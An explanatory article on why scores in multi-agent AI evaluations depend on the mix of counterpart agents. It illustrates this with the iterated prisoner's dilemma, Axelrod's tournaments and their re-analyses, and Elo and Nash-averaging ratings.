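# Why multi-agent evaluation scores depend on the population of counterpart agents

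## What a multi-agent evaluation measures

In a multi-agent evaluation, an AI agent plays, bargains or works with other agents, and testers score the outcome. The outcome depends on those other agents as well as the one being tested, so replacing those other agents can change the tested agent's score, its rank among its rivals and the testers' verdict.

Most tests of AI systems use a fixed set of questions, so the twelfth question is the same however a system answered the eleventh. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of test agent versus task, and distinguishes it from agent versus agent, where the task is to beat another agent. The choice of questions can still affect the results of a fixed test, since a suite with many problems of one kind favours systems that are good at that kind. In a game, however, the other player's third move may be a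 reply to the tested agent's second, so two agents that meet the same opponent can end up in quite different situations.

Each agent's behaviour is part of the environment that the others face, so behaviour that works with one set of co-players can become useless with another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds a test suite on this fact. It gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or the majority on the road. The proportion could also shift from one day to the next, for instance if a competitor recalls its product, so the same software may have to cope with different traffic.

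### Policies, counterparts and a game to try them on

An agent is anything that observes its situation and acts on it, such as a program that haggles over the price of a used car. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. For example, the haggling program's policy might be to refuse the first offer and accept the second. Policies can also involve chance, so formally a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far.

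The agent under test is the focal agent. Any other agent it deals with, artificial or human, is a counterpart. The counterpart population is the set of possible counterparts and how often the focal agent meets each one. For the haggling program, this population might have nine private buyers for every professional dealer.

Much of the research on cooperation uses social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. A fishery is an everyday example: each boat profits from a larger catch, and all the boats lose if the stock collapses. The best-known formal case has two players, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* traces it to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs used from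 here on, the points are:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the focal agent, 5 for the counterpart |
| **Focal agent defects** | 5 for the focal agent, 0 for the counterpart | 1 each |

The focal agent earns more by defecting whatever the counterpart does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects. The counterpart faces the same payoffs, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

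Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) give general conditions for a social dilemma in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have a reason to defect out of greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The third inequality means that players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma here satisfies it, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, and gives players both reasons to defect. This definition is slightly wider than the everyday one because it includes the stag hunt, in which a player's only reason to defect is fear that the other will.

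The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the counterparts matter only when it is repeated, because in a single round defecting always scores more. In a ten-round match, each agent could follow one of three policies: always cooperate, always defect, or tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the counterpart's previous move. The focal agent's total points and the share of its moves that are cooperative are as follows.

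| Counterpart | Focal agent: always cooperate | Focal agent: tit for tat | Focal agent: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 50 (0%) |
| Tit for tat | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 14 (0%) |
| Always defect | 0 (100%) | 9 (10%) | 10 (0%) |

Against a population of half unconditional cooperators and half defectors, a policy that always defects averages 30 points and tit for tat averages 19.5. If tit-for-tat players replace the cooperators, the always-defect average drops to 12, while tit for tat still averages 19.5. The ranking reverses even though neither of the evaluated policies has changed.

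### Who fills the other seats

Testers have to choose counterparts for the focal agent, and the easiest choice is the agent itself. In self-play, all the players are copies of one agent or agents trained together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the weakness of self-play with a game of ten identical levers. Two players each pull one lever, and they score a point only if they pull the same one. An agent trained with its own copy can settle on the fourth lever, for example, and score a point every time.

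Cross-play pairs or groups agents that different people built or that come from separate training runs. If the fourth-lever agent is paired with a partner from another run, which may have settled on any of the ten levers, its expected score is 0.1. The score is low because the new partner probably follows a different convention, not because the agent has become worse. Cross-play can cover a single pairing or every possible match-up, as in *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models.

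Ad hoc teamwork is the harder task of cooperating with teammates without having trained together or agreed on anything in advance. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) compare it to strangers in a park helping an injured cyclist. Someone must call an ambulance and someone must check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language. Their procedure for comparing two candidate agents makes explicit that the result depends on the teammates.

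1. Draw a task from a stated domain.
2. Draw a team from a stated pool of possible teammates, keeping only teams whose expected score reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
5. Repeat, and add up the scores.

The procedure shows only that the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate in that domain and over that pool. The minimum in the second step also affects the result. It excludes teams that could not do the task, so a candidate that is especially good at helping such teams has little chance to show it.

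These teammates all want the same thing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to strangers whose interests only partly agree, as in a social dilemma. An agent then also has to work out whom it can trust and avoid being exploited.

To compare many agents fairly, testers often pair each focal agent in turn with the same fixed set of counterparts, called a background population. In the 2024 Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents, the organisers based background agents on familiar human types such as the naive altruist, the stubborn negotiator and the person who cooperates if others do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the design. Because the background is fixed, a difference between two focal agents'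 scores is not due to one of them having easier counterparts, but the same difference might not appear against another background.

### Three things a score may record

Even after the counterparts are chosen, "the score" can mean several things. It may be the focal agent's own payoff, its cooperation rate (the share of its choices that count as cooperative), or a measure of how the whole group does. The group measure is usually the mean payoff of all agents in the group, which is how Du and colleagues define social welfare.

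*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that shows how far these can diverge. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the pool reaches the target by the end, each player keeps whatever it has not contributed. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability.

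Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 90%, the focal agent contributes nothing, and its five partners contribute 24 units each. The pool reaches exactly the target of 120. The focal agent keeps all 40 of its units, so it gets the highest payoff the game allows with a cooperation rate of zero. The group's mean payoff is 20, the highest possible at this level of risk, because the group met the target without contributing more than it needed to. The mean would also be 20 under an equal split, so it doesn't show that the partners kept only 16 each.

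If the same agent instead has five partners who contribute exactly 20 each, the pool reaches only 100 and the group misses the target. The focal agent's expected payoff falls from 40 to 4, although its policy and cooperation rate are unchanged, and each partner's expected payoff is 2. An agent that contributed 20 would keep 20 with either set of partners, so it would rank below the focal agent by payoff with the earlier partners and above it with these.

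A group can have a high cooperation rate and still do poorly. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, six players who all contribute their equal share keep 20 units each, while six who contribute nothing can expect 36 each. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) similarly concludes that rewards and punishments can raise cooperation in a population and still lower its total payoff, once the cost of the incentives is counted. On similar grounds, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) argues that benchmarks should put welfare ahead of the frequency of cooperation. Measuring welfare would help with the low-risk case, but it would not identify an agent that contributed nothing while its partners made up the difference, so individual payoffs should be reported alongside the welfare score.

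Cooperation rates are also hard to compare because, outside simple games, researchers have to decide what counts as cooperating. In their 2017 work on sequential social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies, not single actions, and is usually a matter of degree. In one of their games, two players collect apples, and either can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. The researchers measured aggression by how often each player fired, relative to the time both were in play. They then had to choose two cut-off points on that scale to classify policies as cooperative or defecting, with those in between counted as neither. The Concordia Contest instead measured the proportion of agents in the whole group, including counterparts, that played cooperatively. Two cooperation scores of 0.7 may therefore measure different quantities.

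### The policy stays, the score moves

A policy belongs to the agent. Tit for tat is the same rule whether it meets cooperators or defectors, even though its moves are entirely different in the two cases. Adapting to a counterpart within a match is part of following the policy and does not amount to a new one. (An agent that goes on learning after the test is another matter, since then the policy changes as well.)

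The score belongs to the policy and the counterparts together. If u(π, c) is the average result of policy π with counterpart c, and w(c) is the share of matches in which the focal agent meets c, then the average score is

score(π, w) = Σ w(c) × u(π, c), summed over all counterparts c.

In games with more than two players, c stands for a group of counterparts. Changing w can change the score even when π is fixed, as happened when tit-for-tat players replaced the cooperators in the ten-round match. The worst result also depends on which counterparts are in the set, so reporting it instead of the average does not solve the problem.

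Inferring a policy from a score is just as unsafe. In self-play, always cooperate and tit for tat both score 30 points and cooperate 100% of the time. Their behavior differs only against a partner that defects, when always cooperate keeps cooperating for nothing and tit for tat stops after one round. Huynh and colleagues make the same point about language models. When copies of one model fill all six seats, a model that weighs the stakes and a model that follows a fixed habit can produce the same pattern of play, so success in self-play is not evidence that a model would adjust to different partners.

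This matters for numeric release thresholds, which are scores set in advance, for instance in a safety framework, to decide whether a developer may release a model or must add safeguards first. If the threshold were 50% cooperative moves in the ten-round match, tit for tat would pass with 100% among cooperators and fail with 10% among defectors. A score has a definite meaning only for the counterparts in the test, and the model may meet different agents after release.

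## Game theory and strategy tournaments: no strategy is best against everyone

The choice of counterparts would matter less if it changed an agent's score but not the conclusion drawn from it. For example, an agent might score above a threshold whichever counterparts it meets, or outscore a rival whichever counterparts the two are scored against. For two-player games, simple algebra shows when this happens.

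For an agent a in a mix of counterparts m, the average score defined earlier is

V(a, m) = Σ m(j) × V(a, j),

where m(j) is the share of matches with counterpart j and V(a, j) is the average result with j.

Suppose an agent passes if its average score across a population of counterparts is at least k. It passes in every population only if it scores at least k with each kind of counterpart, because a population may contain only one kind. Scoring at least k with each kind is also enough, because an average cannot fall below its smallest term. Likewise, the agent fails in every population only if it scores below k with every kind. If it scores at least k with some kinds and below k with others, the result depends on the population.

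To compare two agents, a and b, subtract one average from the other:

V(a, m) − V(b, m) = Σ m(j) × [V(a, j) − V(b, j)].

Agent a outranks agent b in every mix of counterparts only if a does better than b against each one. If b does better against even one counterpart, b ranks higher in any population with enough of that counterpart.

Testers who know something about the population can use a weaker test. For example, if they are sure that at least half of the counterparts will be human, they only need to check populations that are all human or half human and half one other type. Both tests assume that a counterpart behaves the same way whatever the mix. If counterparts learn from one another, V(a, j) changes with m, and checking counterparts one at a time is no longer enough.

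In games for three or more players, j stands for a whole combination of counterparts. Passing against every combination is still sufficient for passing in every population, for the same reason as before, but it may not be necessary. Suppose an agent has two partners, drawn at random from a population in which some drivers keep left and others keep right. The agent scores 10 if its partners keep to the same side and 4 if they don't, and the pass mark is 5. Partners differ at most half the time, when the population is evenly split, so the agent's average never falls below 7. It passes in every population even though it fails against mismatched partners, one of the three possible combinations. But if groups aren't formed at random and mismatched partners meet more often than they would by chance, the agent may fail.

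### A ranking that flips twice

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how easily sensible policies fail these tests. Tit for tat (TFT) scores 30 points with another TFT player and 9 with a defector, while always-defect scores 14 and 10. If a share r of the population plays TFT and the rest always defect, the averages are:

- TFT: 30r + 9(1 − r) = 9 + 21r
- Always-defect: 14r + 10(1 − r) = 10 + 4r

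Always-defect and TFT score the same when r = 1/17, or about 6%. Always-defect scores higher below that share, and TFT scores higher above it. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives the same figure for a match of unknown length in which each round counts 90% as much as the one before, because the totals are the same.

Adding unconditional cooperators to the population can put always-defect back ahead of TFT. Always-defect scores 50 points against each cooperator and TFT scores only 30, so always-defect gains 20 points on TFT. It also gains 1 point on TFT for each defector in the population, but loses 16 for each TFT player. The table shows how adding cooperators changes both strategies' average scores and the share of TFT's moves that are cooperative.

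| Population | TFT's points | Always-defect's points | TFT's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% TFT, 98% defectors | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12% |
| 50% TFT, 50% defectors | 19.5 | 12 | 55% |
| 50% TFT, 40% cooperators, 10% defectors | 27.9 | 28 | 91% |
| 50% TFT, 50% cooperators | 30 | 32 | 100% |

The counterpart population is much more cooperative in the last row than in the second, and this helps the defector more than it helps TFT. A textbook chapter, *Direct Reciprocity*, gives a similar case with five strategies, including an unconditional cooperator, in which always-defect comes first and TFT third.

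A pass mark for cooperation has the same problem. TFT cooperates in 10% of its moves with defectors and in 100% with the other two types, so its cooperation rate is 10% plus 90% of the share of counterparts that cooperate with it. It reaches a 60% mark only if that share is at least 5/9. Always-cooperate passes and always-defect fails in every mix, because neither responds to its counterpart. To guarantee 60% against any counterpart, an agent would have to cooperate with a defector in six rounds out of ten. It would then score 4 points to the defector's 34, whereas TFT scores 9 to the defector's 14.

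Only one comparison among the three policies holds in every mix of them, which is that TFT never ranks below always-cooperate. TFT does as well as always-cooperate against cooperators and other TFT players, and better against defectors. But a result that holds for every mix of one set of counterparts may not hold when another counterpart is added. *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) includes a strategy called mistrust, which defects in the first round and then copies its counterpart like TFT. Against mistrust, always-cooperate loses the first round and scores 27. TFT retaliates, so the two take turns defecting, and TFT scores 25.

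### Axelrod's proposition

Axelrod proved that the problem extends beyond these policies. In his version of the repeated game, nobody knows which round will be the last, and each round counts only a fraction w as much as the one before. The fraction is below 1 because the match may end and because players may care less about later payoffs. He showed with only two counterparts that if w is high enough, no strategy is best against every strategy the other player might use.

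The first counterpart always defects, whatever the focal agent does. In each round, the agent therefore earns P (1 point) by defecting and S (0 points) by cooperating, so its best reply is to defect in every round, including the first.

The second counterpart is a permanent retaliator. It cooperates until the focal agent defects, and from then on it always defects. An agent that never defects earns R in every round, for a total of R + wR + w²R + …, which equals R/(1 − w). An agent that defects in the first round earns T once and at most P in each later round, for a total of at most T + wP/(1 − w). Never defecting is worth more if

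R/(1 − w) > T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to w > (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this means w must be above 1/2. At w = 0.9, never defecting against the retaliator earns 30 points, while defecting at once earns at most 14. The best reply to the retaliator must therefore cooperate in the first round, while the best reply to the defector must defect. No strategy can do both, because the agent chooses its first move before it has observed its counterpart. Tossing a coin does not help, since the agent then sometimes makes the wrong first move against each.

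The proof does not establish how much a good strategy has to lose. TFT gives up only one point against the defector and none against the retaliator. It gives up far more against an unconditional cooperator, scoring 30 points in ten rounds when 50 are available. To get the other 20, an agent would have to discover that its counterpart never retaliates. But an unconditional cooperator and a permanent retaliator behave identically until someone defects. A trial defection gains points against the first and loses many against the second, so whether it is worth trying depends on how common each of them is.

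Planning for the worst possible counterpart does not produce a strategy that is best against everyone. Axelrod contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with chess, where a player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move because their interests are completely opposed. A player who assumes the same in the prisoner's dilemma will always defect and never find out which counterparts would have cooperated.

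Even if no strategy is best against everyone, one might be evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, selection by payoff removes any rare alternatives. The counterpart population would then stop changing, and so would the scores. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argue that this cannot happen with a pure strategy (one that never leaves a move to chance).

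TFT can fall short of this in the ten-round match. In a population of TFT players, a few unconditional cooperators earn the same 30 points as everyone else, so selection does not remove them. If a few mistrust players then arrive, the cooperators earn 27 points against each of them while TFT players earn 25, so the cooperators begin to spread. Once there are enough cooperators, defectors can do well too.

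Boyd and Lorberbaum's result covers pure strategies in the repeated game, so it does not by itself rule out stability for strategies that use chance. Axelrod also proved that in a population of only TFT players, no other strategy can earn more than TFT if w is high enough (at least 2/3 with the usual payoffs). The two results are compatible because Axelrod's theorem allows ties, and the tie between TFT and always-cooperate lasts only until a third strategy breaks it.

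### Axelrod's two tournaments

Even if no strategy is best against everyone, one may be best against the strategies that people write. To find out, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament. He received fourteen entries. Each played 200 rounds with every other entry, with a copy of itself and with a program that moved at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by average points per match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each earn 600. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with 504. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.

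The top eight entries were all "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They scored about 600 points with one another, so their ranking depended on their matches with the entries that weren't nice. Two of those entries affected the ranking so much that Axelrod called them kingmakers.

Leslie Downing submitted the more important kingmaker, a program that estimated how its counterpart responded to cooperation and defection, then chose whatever seemed likely to score highest. It initially assumed that the counterpart would not respond, so it defected in the first two rounds. TFT's replies led it to estimate that cooperating would score more, and TFT scored 597 in their match. Morton Davis's entry, which was also nice, scored 194 against the same program. Their results against Downing's program account for about 27 of the 33 points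 between TFT in first place and Davis's entry in eighth.

Downing's program came tenth, but its presence decided the winner. Recalculating the averages in Axelrod's published score table without its matches lowers TFT to about 498 points and raises Rudy Nydegger's entry to about 509, moving it from third place to first.

Axelrod also identified three programs that would have beaten TFT if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample, but nobody entered it in the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th.

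That second tournament attracted 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants had all seen an analysis of the first. Matches varied in length, averaging 151 rounds, so a program could not plan to defect at the end. Rapoport submitted TFT again and it won again, though only by 434.7 points to 433.9. The permanent retaliator fell from seventh of 14 in the first tournament to 52nd of 62 in the second (Axelrod, 2000, *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*). Some counterparts defected occasionally to see what would happen, and the retaliator then defected for the rest of the match, which greatly lowered both scores.

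Axelrod checked how much the result of his second tournament depended on the mix of entrants. He found five entries whose matches almost completely predicted a program's overall score, and he had each represent a bloc of opponents. A sixth bloc represented the part of the scores that the five did not predict. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time making one bloc five times as large. Tit for Tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, which Axelrod considered strong evidence of its robustness.

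An entry by Robert Leyland won the other one. It begins by cooperating and then tests how much it can defect without retaliation, and the enlarged bloc let it defect a good deal. TFT withstood large changes in the mix, as Axelrod said, but changing only the proportions of existing opponents was enough to move Leyland's program from 49th place in the real tournament to first.

### Changing the design and the field

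Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the first tournament and argued that TFT's success depended on the format, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. (Amnon Rapoport, the lead author, had co-written the entry that came sixth, and is not the Rapoport who submitted TFT.)

To test the format, they ran a tournament for each of the 756,756 ways to divide the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30%. In a contest among the eight nice programs alone, TFT tied for last with three others. The new format changes the results largely because it changes the counterparts. Finalists mostly meet other nice programs, so TFT loses the advantage it had gained from the kingmakers.

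Ranking the programs by matches won instead of points put TFT last with no wins, because a program that only repays defections can never finish a match ahead. Across the fifteen programs, the rankings by points and by wins were almost uncorrelated (−0.10).

Their argument about payoffs is more tentative. They conjecture that TFT might lose if a single defection did far more damage than it does with the usual payoffs, and cite another researcher's simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners. They did not rerun the tournament with new payoffs.

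A different design would have produced a different winner, though there are good reasons not to prefer the new rankings to the old one. Axelrod had told the entrants to maximise points, so ranking them by wins judges them on a task they were not set. Counting wins also makes mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection, since both are draws, which removes the social dilemma from the game.

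In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the tournament's entries running again. Some of the programs make random choices, so the researchers repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the repeats and Otto Borufsen's entry won 31%. Axelrod's single run could easily have had another winner with the same entrants.

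Knight and colleagues then added between one and four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination from a pool of 209, producing nearly 79 million tournaments. TFT still won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. But these were small changes to the field, and larger ones had larger effects. The original programs still made up at least 94% of every field, and many entrants, knowing the result of the first tournament, had designed theirs to resemble TFT or to cooperate well with it.

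| Tournament run by Knight and colleagues | Winner | Winner's cooperation rate | Average cooperation rate | TFT's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 programs | TFT | 92% | 75% | 1st |
| Original programs plus those from a 2012 tournament | A more forgiving relative of TFT | 93% | 73% | 4th |
| Original programs, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | Another original entry | 61% | 65% | Below 10th |
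| 272 strategies | A strategy trained by an evolutionary algorithm | 76% | 63% | Below 16th |

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the row with accidental moves is a little unfair to the original entrants, because many would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors. Even so, it shows that a program's rank without errors is a poor guide to its rank with them. Borufsen's entry, which has extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation, finished ahead of TFT with errors and was also the best of the original programs among the 272.

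The winner among the 272 belongs to a family of strategies that Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained against more than 170 known opponents in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. All of their trained strategies won standard tournaments against those same opponents. This is good evidence that training can fit a strategy to a known population, but weaker evidence about how the strategy will do against an unknown one, although the winner stayed first when Knight and colleagues added the original entries to the field. The winner cooperates with other strong strategies and seems to exploit weak ones, so it benefits when weak ones are present.

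Entrants can also supply counterparts for their own programs. A tournament in 2004, held to mark the anniversary of Axelrod's, allowed participants to submit more than one program. As Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, a team from Southampton University submitted 60. The programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise the score of a chosen member. Three of them took the top places, but their scores are weak evidence of how the three would do without their helpers.

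### Do some traits succeed everywhere?

A strategy may not need to be best against everyone if some traits do well almost everywhere. Axelrod recommended four: not envying the other player's score, never defecting first, answering both cooperation and defection in kind, and not being too clever. In his 2000 essay, he calls niceness, or never defecting first, the best single predictor of success in his tournaments. The ten-round match also gives this view some support, since tit for tat (TFT) overtakes defectors once it makes up only 6% of the population.

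Mathieu and Delahaye agree that some strategies are robust, and tried to show it without choosing the competitors by hand. They entered every deterministic strategy that uses a given amount of memory, in fields of up to about 6,000 strategies. This avoids the bias of hand selection, but each field is still one particular mix of strategies. For example, of the 32 strategies that use only each player's last move, four are different descriptions of always-defect, so an eighth of that field defects unconditionally.

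Mathieu and Delahaye also ran selection by payoff, in which strategies that score well have more copies in the next generation. Always-defect ranked high in a tournament of 49 strategies but fell out of the top ten under selection, because the strategies it exploited died out. Selection therefore removes some of the advantage a strategy gets from weak opponents, and they consider the results of selection partly independent of the starting mix of strategies.

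The independence is only partial. The permanent retaliator was among the three strategies they judged the winners in one of their contests, which had 62 strategies, but it came 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament, which also had 62 entries. A strategy's success also depends on whether it is invading a population or resisting a takeover. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated selection between all pairs of 164 strategies. Strategies trained to maximise total payoff were the best at taking over a population, while those best at resisting a takeover used a handshake, an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other.

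The largest test of general traits is Glynatsi, Knight and Harper's *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024). They drew about 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies from a library of 195 and ran each field through four types of tournament: standard, with accidental moves, with matches that ended at random, and with both complications. A different strategy had the best median place in each type. In the standard tournaments, ten of the top fifteen were trained strategies, while TFT's median place was about a third of the way down the field, according to Glynatsi and Knight's earlier analysis.

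Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well in all these settings, with a few partial exceptions. One exception, a strategy trained in matches with accidental moves, had a median rank in the top 5% of the field in all four tournament types. A strategy can therefore succeed broadly, at least across random samples of opponents from one library. But this strategy was trained against opponents from the same library, so the result does not show how it would do against new kinds of counterparts.

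It also depends on matches being reasonably long. The main results for randomly ending matches include only tournaments in which the chance of ending after each round was 10% or less. When Glynatsi and Knight allowed any chance from 0 to 100%, always-defect had the second-best median place of all 195 strategies in that tournament type. This fits the condition in Axelrod's proposition, since a retaliator can make defection unprofitable only if the match is likely to continue.

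Based on their winners, Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being a little envious and being clever, which reverses two of Axelrod's four rules. They keep his rule of niceness, but only for long games or games without errors. They also advise quick retaliation in short matches and generosity in matches with accidental moves. These traits carry over from one field of opponents to another, but an agent has to know something about the setting to apply them.

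Their last recommendation is to adapt to the population, because in most types of tournament the winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This is a correlation and may partly be a by-product of reciprocity, since a strategy that copies its counterparts will tend to cooperate about as much as they do. Some winners were also well above the average. TFT won the rebuilt second tournament with a cooperation rate 17 percentage points above it, and the winner among the 272 strategies was 13 points above. With accidental moves, the winner was 4 points below. A fixed pass mark of 70% cooperation would have passed the first two of these winners and failed the third.

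## Ratings meant to remove the dependence

A plain average counts a win over a weak counterpart the same as a win over a strong one. Rating systems try to correct for this, so that an agent's score reflects its own strength and not who else entered. The best known is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess and developers now also use to rank Go programs and language models.

### Elo and what it assumes

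Each agent i has a rating r_i, and the predicted probability that agent i beats agent j is

p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

The predicted probability of a win depends only on the difference between the two agents' ratings. An agent 200 points ahead should win 76% of its matches, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. After each match, the agent's rating changes by K × (result − predicted probability), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant such as 16. An agent with a 200-point lead gains about 4 points if it wins and drops about 12 if it loses. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when each agent's total predicted wins equal its actual wins.

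Elo rating differences add, so the odds they predict multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. If every trio of agents follows this rule, it doesn't matter which opponents an agent plays, apart from chance. When a trio breaks the rule, the ratings are a compromise between conflicting results, and that compromise depends on which agents entered.

Rock-paper-scissors breaks the rule completely. Suppose one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, and a match against oneself counts as a draw worth half a win. With one of each in the population, all three have an average score of 0.5. Elo therefore rates them equally and predicts an even match for every pair, although every result is certain. Adding a second scissors player changes the averages.

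| Agent | Average with one of each | Average with two scissors players |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.625 |
| Paper | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5 | (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375 |
| Scissors | (0 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5 | (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5 |

Rock now comes first and paper last, though no agent has changed and paper still beats rock every time. Elo has the same fault. Balduzzi and colleagues give a version in which the favourite in each pair wins 90% of the time. Adding a second copy of the scissors agent raises rock's rating by 63 points and lowers paper's by 63. Elo then predicts that rock will beat paper about two times in three, when it wins one time in ten.

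Copies can distort the ratings even without a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time when there is one of each agent, but only 63% when there are ten copies of B, because the many close matches against B pull the ratings of A and C together. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still describes Elo as susceptible to copies, and tests newer methods by adding copies of agents.

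### Strength and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues show what Elo leaves out by splitting the results into a transitive part, which reflects overall strength, and a cyclic part, which reflects loops such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They first convert each win rate p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for an even match and positive for the favourite. An agent's strength is its average log-odds against all the entrants, including itself at 0. The transitive part of a result is the difference between the two agents' strengths, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

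If three agents beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors cycle with 90% win rates, each has log-odds of 2.2 against one rival and −2.2 against the other. These cancel, so every agent's strength is 0 and the results are entirely cyclic. When results fit Elo exactly, the cyclic part is 0.

A tester can check any trio by adding the log-odds around the loop (A against B, B against C, C against A). Elo can fit the trio only if the sum is 0, regardless of who else entered. But each player's strength is an average over the entrants, so it depends on who they are. After a second scissors player joins, rock's strength is 0.55 and paper's is −0.55.

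Cycles also occur among serious competitors. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to the Go program Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one that relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one that relied on a policy network, which suggests moves. The figures are the share of games won by the program named first.

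| Match | Actual result | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each program two more numbers to describe its place in the cycles. This greatly improves the predictions, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that adding copies of an agent can still distort the extended ratings.

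### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies would make no difference. It works as follows.

1. Put the log-odds for every pair of agents in a table.
2. Imagine a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and try to get the best expected log-odds against the other's choice.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
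4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture gives each agent a third of the weight, and all of them score 0. If a second scissors player joins, the two scissors players get a sixth each, rock and paper keep their thirds, and every score is still 0. Adding an agent that does worse than some other agent against every opponent doesn't change the other scores either, because the added agent gets no weight.

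The scores still depend on which distinct agents took part. If scissors is removed, paper gets all the weight and rock falls behind it. If instead a newcomer joins and beats rock 60% of the time, paper 70% and scissors 80%, the newcomer gets all the weight. The other three are then scored only on how they do against it, so their three-way tie becomes a ranking of rock first, then paper, then scissors. Lanctot and colleagues list this sensitivity to the set of agents among the method's main problems. Small changes in win rates can also move the equilibrium a long way. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one such change lowers an agent's chance of beating the mixture from 50% to about 18%.

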